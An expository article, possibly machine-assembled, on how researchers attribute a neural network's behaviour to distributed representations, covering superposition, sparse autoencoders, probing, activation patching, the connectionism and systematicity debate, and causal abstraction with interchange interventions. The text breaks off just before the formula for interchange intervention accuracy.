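# Causal attribution to distributed representations in neural networks

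## What is a distributed representation, and how is it intervened on?

Causal attribution to distributed representations is the attempt to work out which patterns of activity inside an artificial neural network produce its behavior. This is hard because these networks spread information across many units. A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" usually has no single unit for Paris or for the tower. Many units are active at once, and most of them are also active on sentences about other things. Researchers can read and overwrite any number in the network, but they have to decide which combination of numbers to treat as one representation, and then show that this representation, rather than something else mixed in with it, made the difference to the answer.

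### Neurons, layers and states

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For any one input, the activations of a layer's $d$ neurons form the layer's activation vector, or state. We can picture the state as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, with one axis for each neuron.

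Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions, and feedforward blocks process each position separately. A last step converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. A state in a transformer is therefore located at one layer and one token position.

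The axes of such a vector may have no special status. For example, a network first represents a word as a vector called a word embedding. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could multiply this vector by a random matrix and reverse the change in the weights that follow. The network would behave identically, even though the number in each coordinate would be quite different. A function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons, though the alignment is often poor. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call every coordinate of a state a neuron, whether or not its axis is special in this way.

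### Localist and distributed codes

The simplest way to store a set of concepts would be to give each its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. They contrasted it with a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units represents each entity and each unit helps represent many entities. Their networks still kept separate modules for very different kinds of things, and patterns overlapped only within a module.

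Distributed representations were attractive because they help a network generalise. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee", the adjustment also affects how it responds to "gorilla", whose pattern shares many of those units. But the network can hardly hold "chimpanzee" and "onion" at once if they are alternative patterns over the same units, so Hinton and colleagues needed one module for the agent and another for the patient to record who likes what.

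The word "distributed" covers two properties that the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished in 1991. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises his analysis. If a network sets aside ten neurons for each concept, van Gelder calls its code extended. The code survives damage to any one neuron, and it poses no new problem for causal attribution because researchers can find out what a concept does by silencing its ten neurons. The second property is superposition, in which the same neurons carry several contents. No set of neurons then belongs to one concept, so silencing any set disturbs several. Van Gelder thought superposition makes a representation distributed in the strong sense, though he allowed that it comes in degrees. Interpretability researchers now use "superposition" more narrowly, for the case where a network stores more features than it has neurons.

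*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) borrows an example from Simon Thorpe's work on neural codes to show that representations can share neurons in very different ways. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one per coloured shape. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square activates two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible combinations, and each coloured shape is arbitrarily assigned its own combination.

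These codes differ in what later layers can do with them. In the compositional code, whatever a later neuron has learned about green carries over to every green shape. In the dense code, most colours and shapes can't be picked out by any weighted sum of neurons. On Olah's account, the two codes use the same capacity in different ways, because $m$ on-off neurons can store either about $m$ features that combine freely or exponentially many items that never occur together. Intermediate codes become possible when features combine only a little. In Thorpe's intermediate code, neurons A and B together stand for green and neurons D and E together stand for square, while each neuron on its own responds to several features.

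### Directions and subspaces

The sum A + B is an example of a direction, a weighted combination of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a network of two neurons in which one can check the idea by hand. Its inputs $p$ and $q$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its task is to report whether both are true. The neurons hold

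$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

and the network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs, yet neither neuron holds $p$ or $q$. Weighted combinations do. Up to rounding, $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$ equals $p$, and $-0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$ equals $q$. The weights (0.94, 0.34) give the direction for $p$, which lies twenty degrees away from the first neuron's axis. A single neuron is just the special case of a direction with weight one on itself and zero elsewhere. Several directions together span a subspace, which researchers need when one number cannot hold what they are looking for.

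This kind of distribution can mislead causal attribution, even though Olah treats it as trivial because rotating the axes removes it. Overwriting $h_1$ changes the network's representations of both $p$ and $q$, so an experimenter who tested only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent its two inputs separately.

### Superposition

A rotation separates everything in that small network because it has as many neurons as things to store. There may be no such rotation for a larger network. The announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image classifier responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons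 polysemantic. They use the word "feature" for a property they take a network to represent, such as a text being in Korean. One explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network has more features than neurons and stores the features as directions that overlap slightly.

Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this arrangement. Their toy network receives a list $x$ of artificial features, compresses it to a shorter vector $h = Wx$, and reconstructs the list as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. With twenty features, a five-dimensional $h$ and no ReLU, the trained network kept only the five most important features. With the ReLU, it again kept five when features were active often. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

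Rarity matters because features that share neurons can be misread when they are active together. For example, two neurons can represent five features whose directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the state reads 1 along that feature's direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, their own readings drop to 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU then leave only feature 2, which was inactive. If features 1 and 3 almost never occur together, this error almost never occurs, and the network represents three more features than it has neurons.

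Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat the general case. They suppose that a state is a sum of feature directions $a_j$, each multiplied by the strength $z_j$ of its feature. To read feature $i$, one takes a weighted sum of the neurons with weights $b_i$:

$$x = \sum_j z_j a_j, \qquad \langle b_i, x\rangle = \sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle.$$

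The term for $j = i$ is the signal, and the other terms are interference. To keep the interference small, the weights that read one feature must be nearly perpendicular to the directions that store the others. The storing directions may lie close together, so a network may read a feature along a different direction from the one in which it writes it.

The same framework shows how many features a given number of neurons can represent. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to read every feature by a weighted sum within a fixed error. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A decoder that may use any algorithm needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ neurons, but Garg and colleagues prove that weighted sums need nearly $k^2$. These theorems establish what is possible, but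 not how close trained models come to the limit.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that features are directions, which is a hypothesis. Network architecture provides part of the support for it, since most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a direction in a single step. Word embeddings provided early evidence, because the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but this evidence is patchy. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one set of embeddings, GloVe, scored 75% on such analogies but below 30% on a larger benchmark.

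The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction. Good counterexamples include language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformer language models. A weak version is that some features are directions. Its flaw is that no counterexample can refute it, because any feature that is not a direction can be excluded from the "some".

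Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one feature, in one model, at one place, on one body of data. A transformer that other researchers had trained on move records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers were right only 62 to 75% of the time when they predicted from its states whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% of the time when they predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The states did represent the board linearly, but researchers had first tested a different description of it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, sensibly conclude that a theory of causal explanation should not build in the hypothesis, and should leave the choice of parts to experiment.

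### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and outnumber the neurons, researchers can't find them by inspecting neurons one at a time. They usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on recorded states of the first.

Its encoder takes a state $x$ and computes a longer list of numbers,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

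Each number is the activation of one latent. A latent has its own row of weights in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which measures how well the state matches some pattern over the neurons. The bias acts as a threshold, and the ReLU sets every latent below its threshold to zero. After successful training only a few latents are above zero on any one input, and these few numbers are the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the state from them:

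$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction, so the reconstructed state is a constant plus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small. In a common form the loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1.$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt state is from the original. The second sums the activations of the latents, which penalizes using them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the constant $\lambda$ controls the strength of this penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. *Position* (2025) describes another design that drops the penalty and zeroes all but the $K$ largest latents. Anthropic reported that Bricken and colleagues used a sparse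 autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents.

Directions from methods of this family seem easier for people to interpret than neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports experiments in which 560 people saw nine images that strongly activated either a neuron of an image classifier or a direction extracted by a related method, and then picked which of two further images belonged with them. They did much better with directions, especially in deep layers. People's ability to recognise what a direction responds to is weak evidence that it has a causal role. But the network's score for an image also fell further when the experimenters set extracted directions to zero than when they set single neurons to zero, which suggests that the score depended more on the directions.

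That test had to be a separate step because the loss of a sparse autoencoder contains no term for what the network under study does next. A latent may have an obvious meaning and still match nothing that later layers use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count a trained autoencoder as evidence of one sparse way to describe the states, which leaves open whether other descriptions would work as well. In practice, training a larger autoencoder on the same states can change the list of latents.

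### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train to predict a property from a state. Suppose a probe on a middle layer predicts whether a language model will refuse a request. According to Joshi and colleagues, this shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer. The layer may still not produce the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the middle layer and the refusal by separate routes.

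A probe can succeed even when the feature is missing. In the code with sixteen neurons, one per coloured shape, the summed activation of the four neurons for red shapes predicts "red" perfectly, but Olah remarks that it would be odd to say the code has a feature for red. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that information about a feature has formed in a state from the claim that later computation uses that information. Only an intervention provides evidence about the second claim.

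The crudest intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove a neuron, a direction or a whole state and measure the effect on the output. They commonly replace the removed values with zeros, the average over many inputs, the original values plus random noise, or values from an unrelated input. The choice matters because a state of zeros, for example, may never occur in normal operation. If the network then fails, the cause may be the unusual state more than the loss of information. Geiger and colleagues observe in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation addresses whether a network uses a concept, but not how it uses it.

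Whole-state patching is more informative than ablation. Suppose we run a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and save its state at the last token of "Colosseum" after some middle layer. We then run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", replace the state at the last token of "Tower" after the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the model now continues with "Rome", the patched state carried the information that determines the city. Ablating the state at "Tower" might only have made "Paris" less likely, without putting any particular word in its place.

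Mueller and colleagues express the size of such an effect as a difference. Let $m$ be some measure of the output on input $x$, say the probability of "Paris", let $z_1$ be the state that the model computes by itself and $z_2$ the replacement. The indirect effect through that state is

$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)),$$

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the effect is 0.7.

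Copying a whole state, however, copies every pattern in it. The saved state may also record that the Colosseum is ancient, that it is an amphitheatre and that its name is a single word, so the experimenter cannot tell which of these patterns mattered. Copying the final layer's state at the last position always makes the model give the other sentence's answer, because the next-token scores depend only on that state. To attribute the effect to one pattern, an experimenter has to replace only the part of the state that lies in a chosen subspace.

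## Can a pattern spread over many neurons be a cause?

Replacing the part of a network's state that lies in a subspace is informative only if that part can have effects of its own. Long before anyone could edit a language model, philosophers disputed whether it can. In 1990, three of them argued that for one kind of network it makes no sense to ask which piece of stored information produced an answer.

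### Beliefs as separate causes

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, started from how people ordinarily explain each other's behavior. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on either belief or both, and we normally assume that there is a fact about which.

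Ramsey and colleagues called the view of belief behind this assumption propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs have contents that a sentence can express, help to cause other beliefs and behavior, and are functionally discrete. A person can gain or lose a functionally discrete state without changing the others, and the state can be causally active on one occasion and inactive on another.

Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with a small neural network, Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input is a sentence coded as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the rest. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right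 answers for two sentences outside its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

The network stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. Each answer depends on many weights and on several hidden units, and each weight contributes to the answers for many sentences. In a semantic network, an older kind of memory model, every proposition has its own node with labelled links, and a modeller can delete one node without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues also trained a Network B on the same sixteen sentences as Network A plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from those of Network A, and the researchers could not identify any difference as the stored form of the new sentence.

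Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The network has no functionally discrete, identifiable part that represents a single proposition.
2. Therefore the representation of a single proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Common-sense psychology requires particular beliefs to play causal roles on particular occasions.
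4. Therefore, if the best models of human cognition are networks of this kind, common-sense psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues argued for the stronger conclusion that beliefs would then not exist, a view called eliminativism about belief. This conclusion needs a further premise, because a false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues thought that beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once invoked to explain burning, because nothing in the network is enough like a belief to count as one. They admitted that this is a judgment call. They also took no position on whether human memory works like Network A, so their whole thesis is conditional.

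Only the second step matters for causal attribution in artificial networks, so beliefs can be left aside here. If that step holds, nobody can say whether Network A accepted "Cats have legs" because it had stored "Dogs have legs", "Cats have paws" or some other proposition.

### Where discreteness might lie

Egan's main objection is that the second step does not follow from the first unless a representation has to be a separate, identifiable part in order to cause anything. Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for this assumption. They would have to show that distributed representations cause nothing, which they do not attempt.

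She adds that a cause at one level of description need not be a natural unit at the level below. Geneticists hold that a gene causes sickle-cell anemia, although the complex of chemical structures that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry. (Which level should settle a causal question is a separate dispute.)

The first objection seems to me decisive against the inference as it stands, but it does not dispose of Clouseau.

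 Some distributed states may be causes even though nobody can separate the belief about the hotel from the belief about the train.

Ramsey and colleagues considered the possibility that the separation exists but is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knows the system can still erase only that sentence. A trained network might also have a hidden discrete code. They conceded that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but left it to critics to show that one was likely. Geiger and colleagues' two-neuron network, with its separate directions for $p$ and $q$, is a small example of such a code.

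The comparison between Networks A and B is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ramsey and colleagues trained B separately on the longer list, in the same way as A, rather than adding a sentence to the finished Network A. Networks that start from different random weights usually end with different weights even when trained on the same data, so the widespread differences may have had little to do with "Fish have eggs". A better test would start from Network A's weights and look for a change that adds the new sentence and preserves the other sixteen answers. Egan cites a very simple distributed network, built by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation in this way.

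Other critics looked for discrete states in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Every sentence has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last even when we aren't thinking about them. Most people, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. An activation pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence, and a network has at most one pattern at a time. They also objected to treating a belief as a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions, so it is hard to see how one could be causally active while another was not.

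Egan answers that a belief may lie in the weights while it is stored and in the current activations while it is in use. She points out that theories of the mind as a symbol-processing computer have a similar problem, because the mind cannot store every belief as a separate string of symbols, and these theories have not explained how an unstored belief comes to affect a mental process.

The demand for permanence matters even less for causal attribution, because whatever produced an answer on one occasion only has to exist on that occasion. A network has "at most one pattern" only if the pattern is the whole state. A state that is a sum of several directions contains several patterns at once, and an experimenter can test whether each one made a difference. The four values for "Dogs have fur" are a whole state, so they do not yet give us separate patterns to test.

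### Constituents that are not parts

A parallel dispute concerned the parts of a single thought. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. They called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that thoughts consist of reusable symbols, as sentences consist of words. A network with one unit for Jack, one for loving and one for Jill would activate the same three units for both thoughts.

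Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argued that connectionism faces a dilemma. If a network cannot account for systematicity, it is inadequate as a model of thought. If it accounts for systematicity through processes that respond to the constituents of a representation, it is at best a way of building a conventional symbol system out of neurons.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a construction that he hoped would escape both halves. It treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. Fillers and roles are both vectors. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, one multiplies every element of $f$ by every element of $r$. This is the tensor product, $f \otimes r$. The representation of the whole structure is the sum over its bindings:

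$$s = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i.$$

For example, let Jack be (2, 1) and Jill (1, 2), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "Jack loves Jill" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

and four units hold the four numbers of the result. "Jill loves Jack" gives a different result:

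$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the two name vectors without roles would have given (3, 3) in both cases. To find the lover in the first structure, one multiplies each row by the lover vector, element by element, adds the products and divides by two. The rows give (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for Jack. The same procedure with the beloved vector gives (1, 2), the vector for Jill.

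Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the combined vector does not really contain Jack. Aydede's *Language of Thought* reports their position that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. The word "Jack" occurs in every written copy of "Jack loves Jill", but Jack's vector, (2, 1), does not appear among the numbers 3, 1, 3 and −1. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that a constituent absent in this way cannot cause anything, and that no process can therefore be sensitive to it.

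They also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. The four numbers in the example are also the sum of (3, 3) ⊗ (1, 0) and (1, −1) ⊗ (0, 1), whose fillers don't represent anyone. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that one can also cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A symbol-processing machine cuts at the spaces only because its builders wired it to do so, and a network's wiring can favour one decomposition of a vector in the same way. This is a good reply, and it also weakens the first objection. If wiring determines which pieces of a written sentence have effects, then being visible parts of the sentence isn't enough to make them causes.

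Smolensky's own account of what the constituents do is more guarded. In later work, he holds that a network computes with the activations of its units, which are not meaningful, and not with the elements that are. A critic may take this as an admission that the vector for Jack causes nothing, but that conclusion depends on the assumption that only the basic objects of a computation can be causes. Egan had already challenged an assumption of that kind. Fodor remained unpersuaded and published a further reply to Smolensky in 1997.

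Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argued that the original critique proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a network with one unit per concept and asserted that spreading each concept over several units would change nothing relevant. If that were right, no network could represent structured thoughts. But everyone in the debate agreed that some can, because one can build a network that imitates a conventional computer. Chalmers attributed the error to the assumption that a concept always stays on the same units in the same form. The example above does not fit that assumption, because Jack contributes (2, 2, 1, 1) to the four units as lover and (2, −2, 1, −1) as beloved.

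Chalmers also tested whether a network can use structure that has no explicit parts. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into 13 numbers and to recover the sentences from those numbers. With five words available for each position, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network learned from 75 pairs to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 numbers for its passive version. Chalmers then gave it the other 50 active sentences, and its output decoded to the correct passive sentence all 50 times. The reverse transformation worked equally well.

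The second network never extracted the separate words, and a memorised list of pairs would have failed on new sentences. Its processing must therefore have depended on who loved whom, as the 13 numbers encoded it. The test was easy, however, because the compressing network was trained on all 250 sentences, and the second network's new sentences almost certainly contained only words that had appeared in the same positions in its training sentences. Chalmers also varied whole sentences, rather than isolating the pattern for John within the 13 numbers and changing only that.

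Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that showing a network can be systematic does not explain why thought has to be, since one could just as well wire a network that can represent "Jack loves Jill" only if it can represent something unrelated. Chalmers answered that one could say the same of a differently wired brain, and that what matters is how systems turn out under normal conditions of development. This is a serious issue for psychology, but the causal question is easier, because a single working network is enough to show that constituents without separate tokens can guide processing. Aydede thought in 1997 that whether they can was still an open empirical question, and that Fodor and McLaughlin had offered no real argument that they cannot.

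### Causes as things one can change

Both disputes depend on what counts as a cause, which neither side had said much about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, relies on the interventionist account, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail. On this account, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ changes $Y$. An intervention sets $X$ from outside and must not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, so other influences on $Y$ have to stay fixed. $X$ can have any size or location, so it may be the activation of one neuron or a weighted sum of a thousand activations.

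The two-neuron network answers "true" when its activations add up to more than 1.8. When only $q$ is true, the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, and the network answers "false". Adding the direction for $p$, (0.94, 0.34), changes them to 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is now 1.88, so the network answers "true". This edit doesn't change the value of $q$. The pattern for $p$ is therefore a cause of the answer, although it is spread over both neurons.

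The same test answers Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. To replace Jack with Jill as the lover in "Jack loves Jill", we add the difference between their vectors, bound to the lover role:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four units have changed. The lover is now (1, 2), which is Jill, and the beloved is still (1, 2). A later layer that decodes the lover will change its output, and one that decodes the beloved will not. So one constituent can change while the other stays the same, without either being a separate piece of the representation.

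"Holding the rest fixed" has to mean holding the other patterns fixed, not the other neurons. In the two-neuron network, changing $p$ from 0 to 1 with the second neuron fixed lowers $q$ by 0.36. A causal claim about a distributed pattern therefore requires a list of the other patterns in the state. The objection that vectors have many decompositions still holds in one respect, because a different list changes which edits count as changing one thing at a time. Experimenters have to choose a list before they can find out whether its members have separate effects.

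An intervention may also have an effect in one situation and none in another. When $q$ is false, switching $p$ on raises the sum only to 1.28, and the answer stays "false". If either of Clouseau's two beliefs would have been enough for his conclusion, removing only one would not change that conclusion. Yetman acknowledges such redundant causes and notes that a null result therefore does not prove that a state had no causal role.

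Yetman's paper also shows how far the debate has moved from beliefs. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about both its streets and the ink available at the printing works. It represents the streets to a driver who navigates by it, but not the ink, because the driver's use of the map has nothing to do with ink. Yetman leaves open whether states that meet the conditions are beliefs.

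The main example is the Othello transformer. Its developers trained a version of it on data from which they had removed a quarter of the game tree, and 99.98% of its moves on ordinary games were still legal, so a memorised table of moves is an implausible explanation. Nanda and colleagues then added a direction to its states that changed a square from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This fit makes the result good evidence, because an edit that merely damaged the state could also have changed the moves. For board squares, at least, this looks like the hidden discrete code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would count against them. However, the code is in the activations, so it doesn't establish whether a network stores general facts such as "Dogs have fur" in separable form in its weights.

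### Patterns that cannot be changed separately

Superposition makes it harder to change one feature at a time. In the earlier example, five features have directions spaced 72 degrees apart in the space of two neurons. The readings of any two features determine the values of both neurons, and therefore the readings of the other three features. So, strictly speaking, no intervention can change feature 1 while holding all the others fixed.

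The threshold in the next layer may correct this when no other feature is active. But if feature 3 is already active and an experimenter adds the direction for feature 1, the two interfere and the next layer detects only feature 2. The experimenter meant to test feature 1 but has in effect replaced feature 3 with feature 2. How separable the patterns are therefore depends on which other features are active.

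More neurons would solve that problem. Smolensky notes that different combinations of patterns are guaranteed to remain distinguishable if the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, but that $n$ such patterns need at least $n$ units.

He also describes a case in which no number of units is enough. Suppose a network represents two-letter strings by binding each letter to its position. The representations of "ax" and "by" then have the same sum as those of "ay" and "bx", because both pairs contain the same four bindings. Likewise, superimposing "Jack loves Jill" and "Tom loves Ann" in this code produces the same state as superimposing "Jack loves Ann" and "Tom loves Jill". An experimenter cannot intervene on whom Jack loves in that state, because the state does not determine it.

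For less extreme cases, Yetman recommends a check from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. After researchers intervene on the information about one property, probes for another property should give roughly the same predictions as before. If they do not, the two contents may share a single vehicle, and Yetman counts this as a finding about the network. He also points out that overlapping causes are a problem for every science that intervenes on complex systems, including neuroscience, where researchers stimulate brain regions with magnetic pulses.

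This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks distributed patterns cannot be causes at all, but it gives less support to a claim about one particular pattern. The check covers only properties that someone has trained a probe for, and a probe may find information that later layers no longer use. If every edit that changes one content also changes the other, the evidence supports attributing the effect to both together and gives no basis for dividing it between them. If Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train were inseparable in this way, Ramsey and colleagues would be right that nobody could say which one he had used.

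## How is the causal role of a distributed pattern tested?

Experimenters use causal abstraction to test whether the patterns they have listed have separate effects. They write a hypothesis about the network as a small causal model, match the model's variables with parts of the network, make corresponding changes in both, and compare the outputs.

### The hypothesis as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. Geiger and colleagues remark in *Causal Abstraction* that we therefore already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. We lack a simpler account that people can follow and that is still true of the network.

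Suppose a network reads two bounds and a price, and answers "yes" if the price lies between the bounds. It might check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. Or it might find the bounds' midpoint and check whether the price is close enough to it. Both procedures give the right answer for every price, so the network's ordinary answers can't show which one it uses. But the procedures have different intermediate variables, so an experimenter who changes those variables should get different answers depending on which procedure the network uses.

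An alignment map says which part of the network's state stands for which variable, and translates the values of one into values of the other. Write $N$ for the network, $H$ for the small model, $x$ for an input, $I$ for an intervention on the network and $\tau$ for the translation. The small model is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(N_I(x)) = H_{\tau(I)}(\tau(x)).$$

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate first and then make the corresponding intervention on the small model. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) treat this kind of equation as the fundamental rule of abstraction and derive several published definitions from it.

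The definitions differ in which interventions have to satisfy the rule. The strict version covers every intervention on the aligned parts, including those that set values no input would produce. Experiments normally use a weaker version based on interchange interventions, which give a part of the network only values that it takes on some other input. An experimenter can find out what such a value should stand for by running the small model on that other input, whereas the meaning of an arbitrary vector may be unknown.

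### Swapping part of a state

An interchange intervention uses two inputs. The base is the input on which we want to change the answer, and the source supplies the new value. To swap only a subspace, we choose $k$ perpendicular directions of length one that span it, and write them as the columns of a matrix $P$. The new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + PP^{T}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

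Multiplying by $P^{T}$ gives the difference between the two states along each of the $k$ chosen directions, and multiplying by $P$ converts those $k$ numbers back into a change in the neurons' activations. The component of the base state perpendicular to the subspace stays the same. If the subspace is the entire space, the formula reduces to whole-state patching.

For example, suppose a network of two neurons stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = a - b$, and outputs $h_1 + h_2 = 2a$. The base has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so its state is (1, 1) and its output is 2. The source has $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, so its state is (4, 2) and its output is 6. We hypothesize that the network stores $a$ in one variable and doubles it. If we give that variable its source value, the output should be 6.

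| What we swap | New state | Values it encodes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron $h_1$ alone | (4, 1) | $a = 2.5$, $b = 1.5$ | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 3) | $a = 3$, $b = 0$ | 6 |
| The direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, 0) | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 2 |
| The whole state | (4, 2) | $a = 3$, $b = 1$ | 6 |

Swapping the first neuron produces a mixture that matches neither input. Swapping along (1, 1) sets $a$ to its source value and leaves $b$ unchanged, although both neurons change. Swapping along (1, −1) changes only $b$, which has no effect on the output.

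Finding the right direction takes more than one pair of inputs. The direction (3, 1) runs from this base to this source, so swapping along it copies the whole source state and also gives 6. But if the source has $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the output should stay at 2, and a swap along (3, 1) changes it to 2.8. Whole-state patching passes this test with every pair because the output never depends on $b$, so the test can't detect that $b$ has changed too.

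### Interchange intervention accuracy

Experimenters therefore repeat the swap over many pairs and count how often the network's answer matches the prediction. Let $N_{b \leftarrow s}$ be the network's answer on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$, and $H_{b \leftarrow s}$ the small model's answer after the corresponding change. For a set $D$ of pairs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

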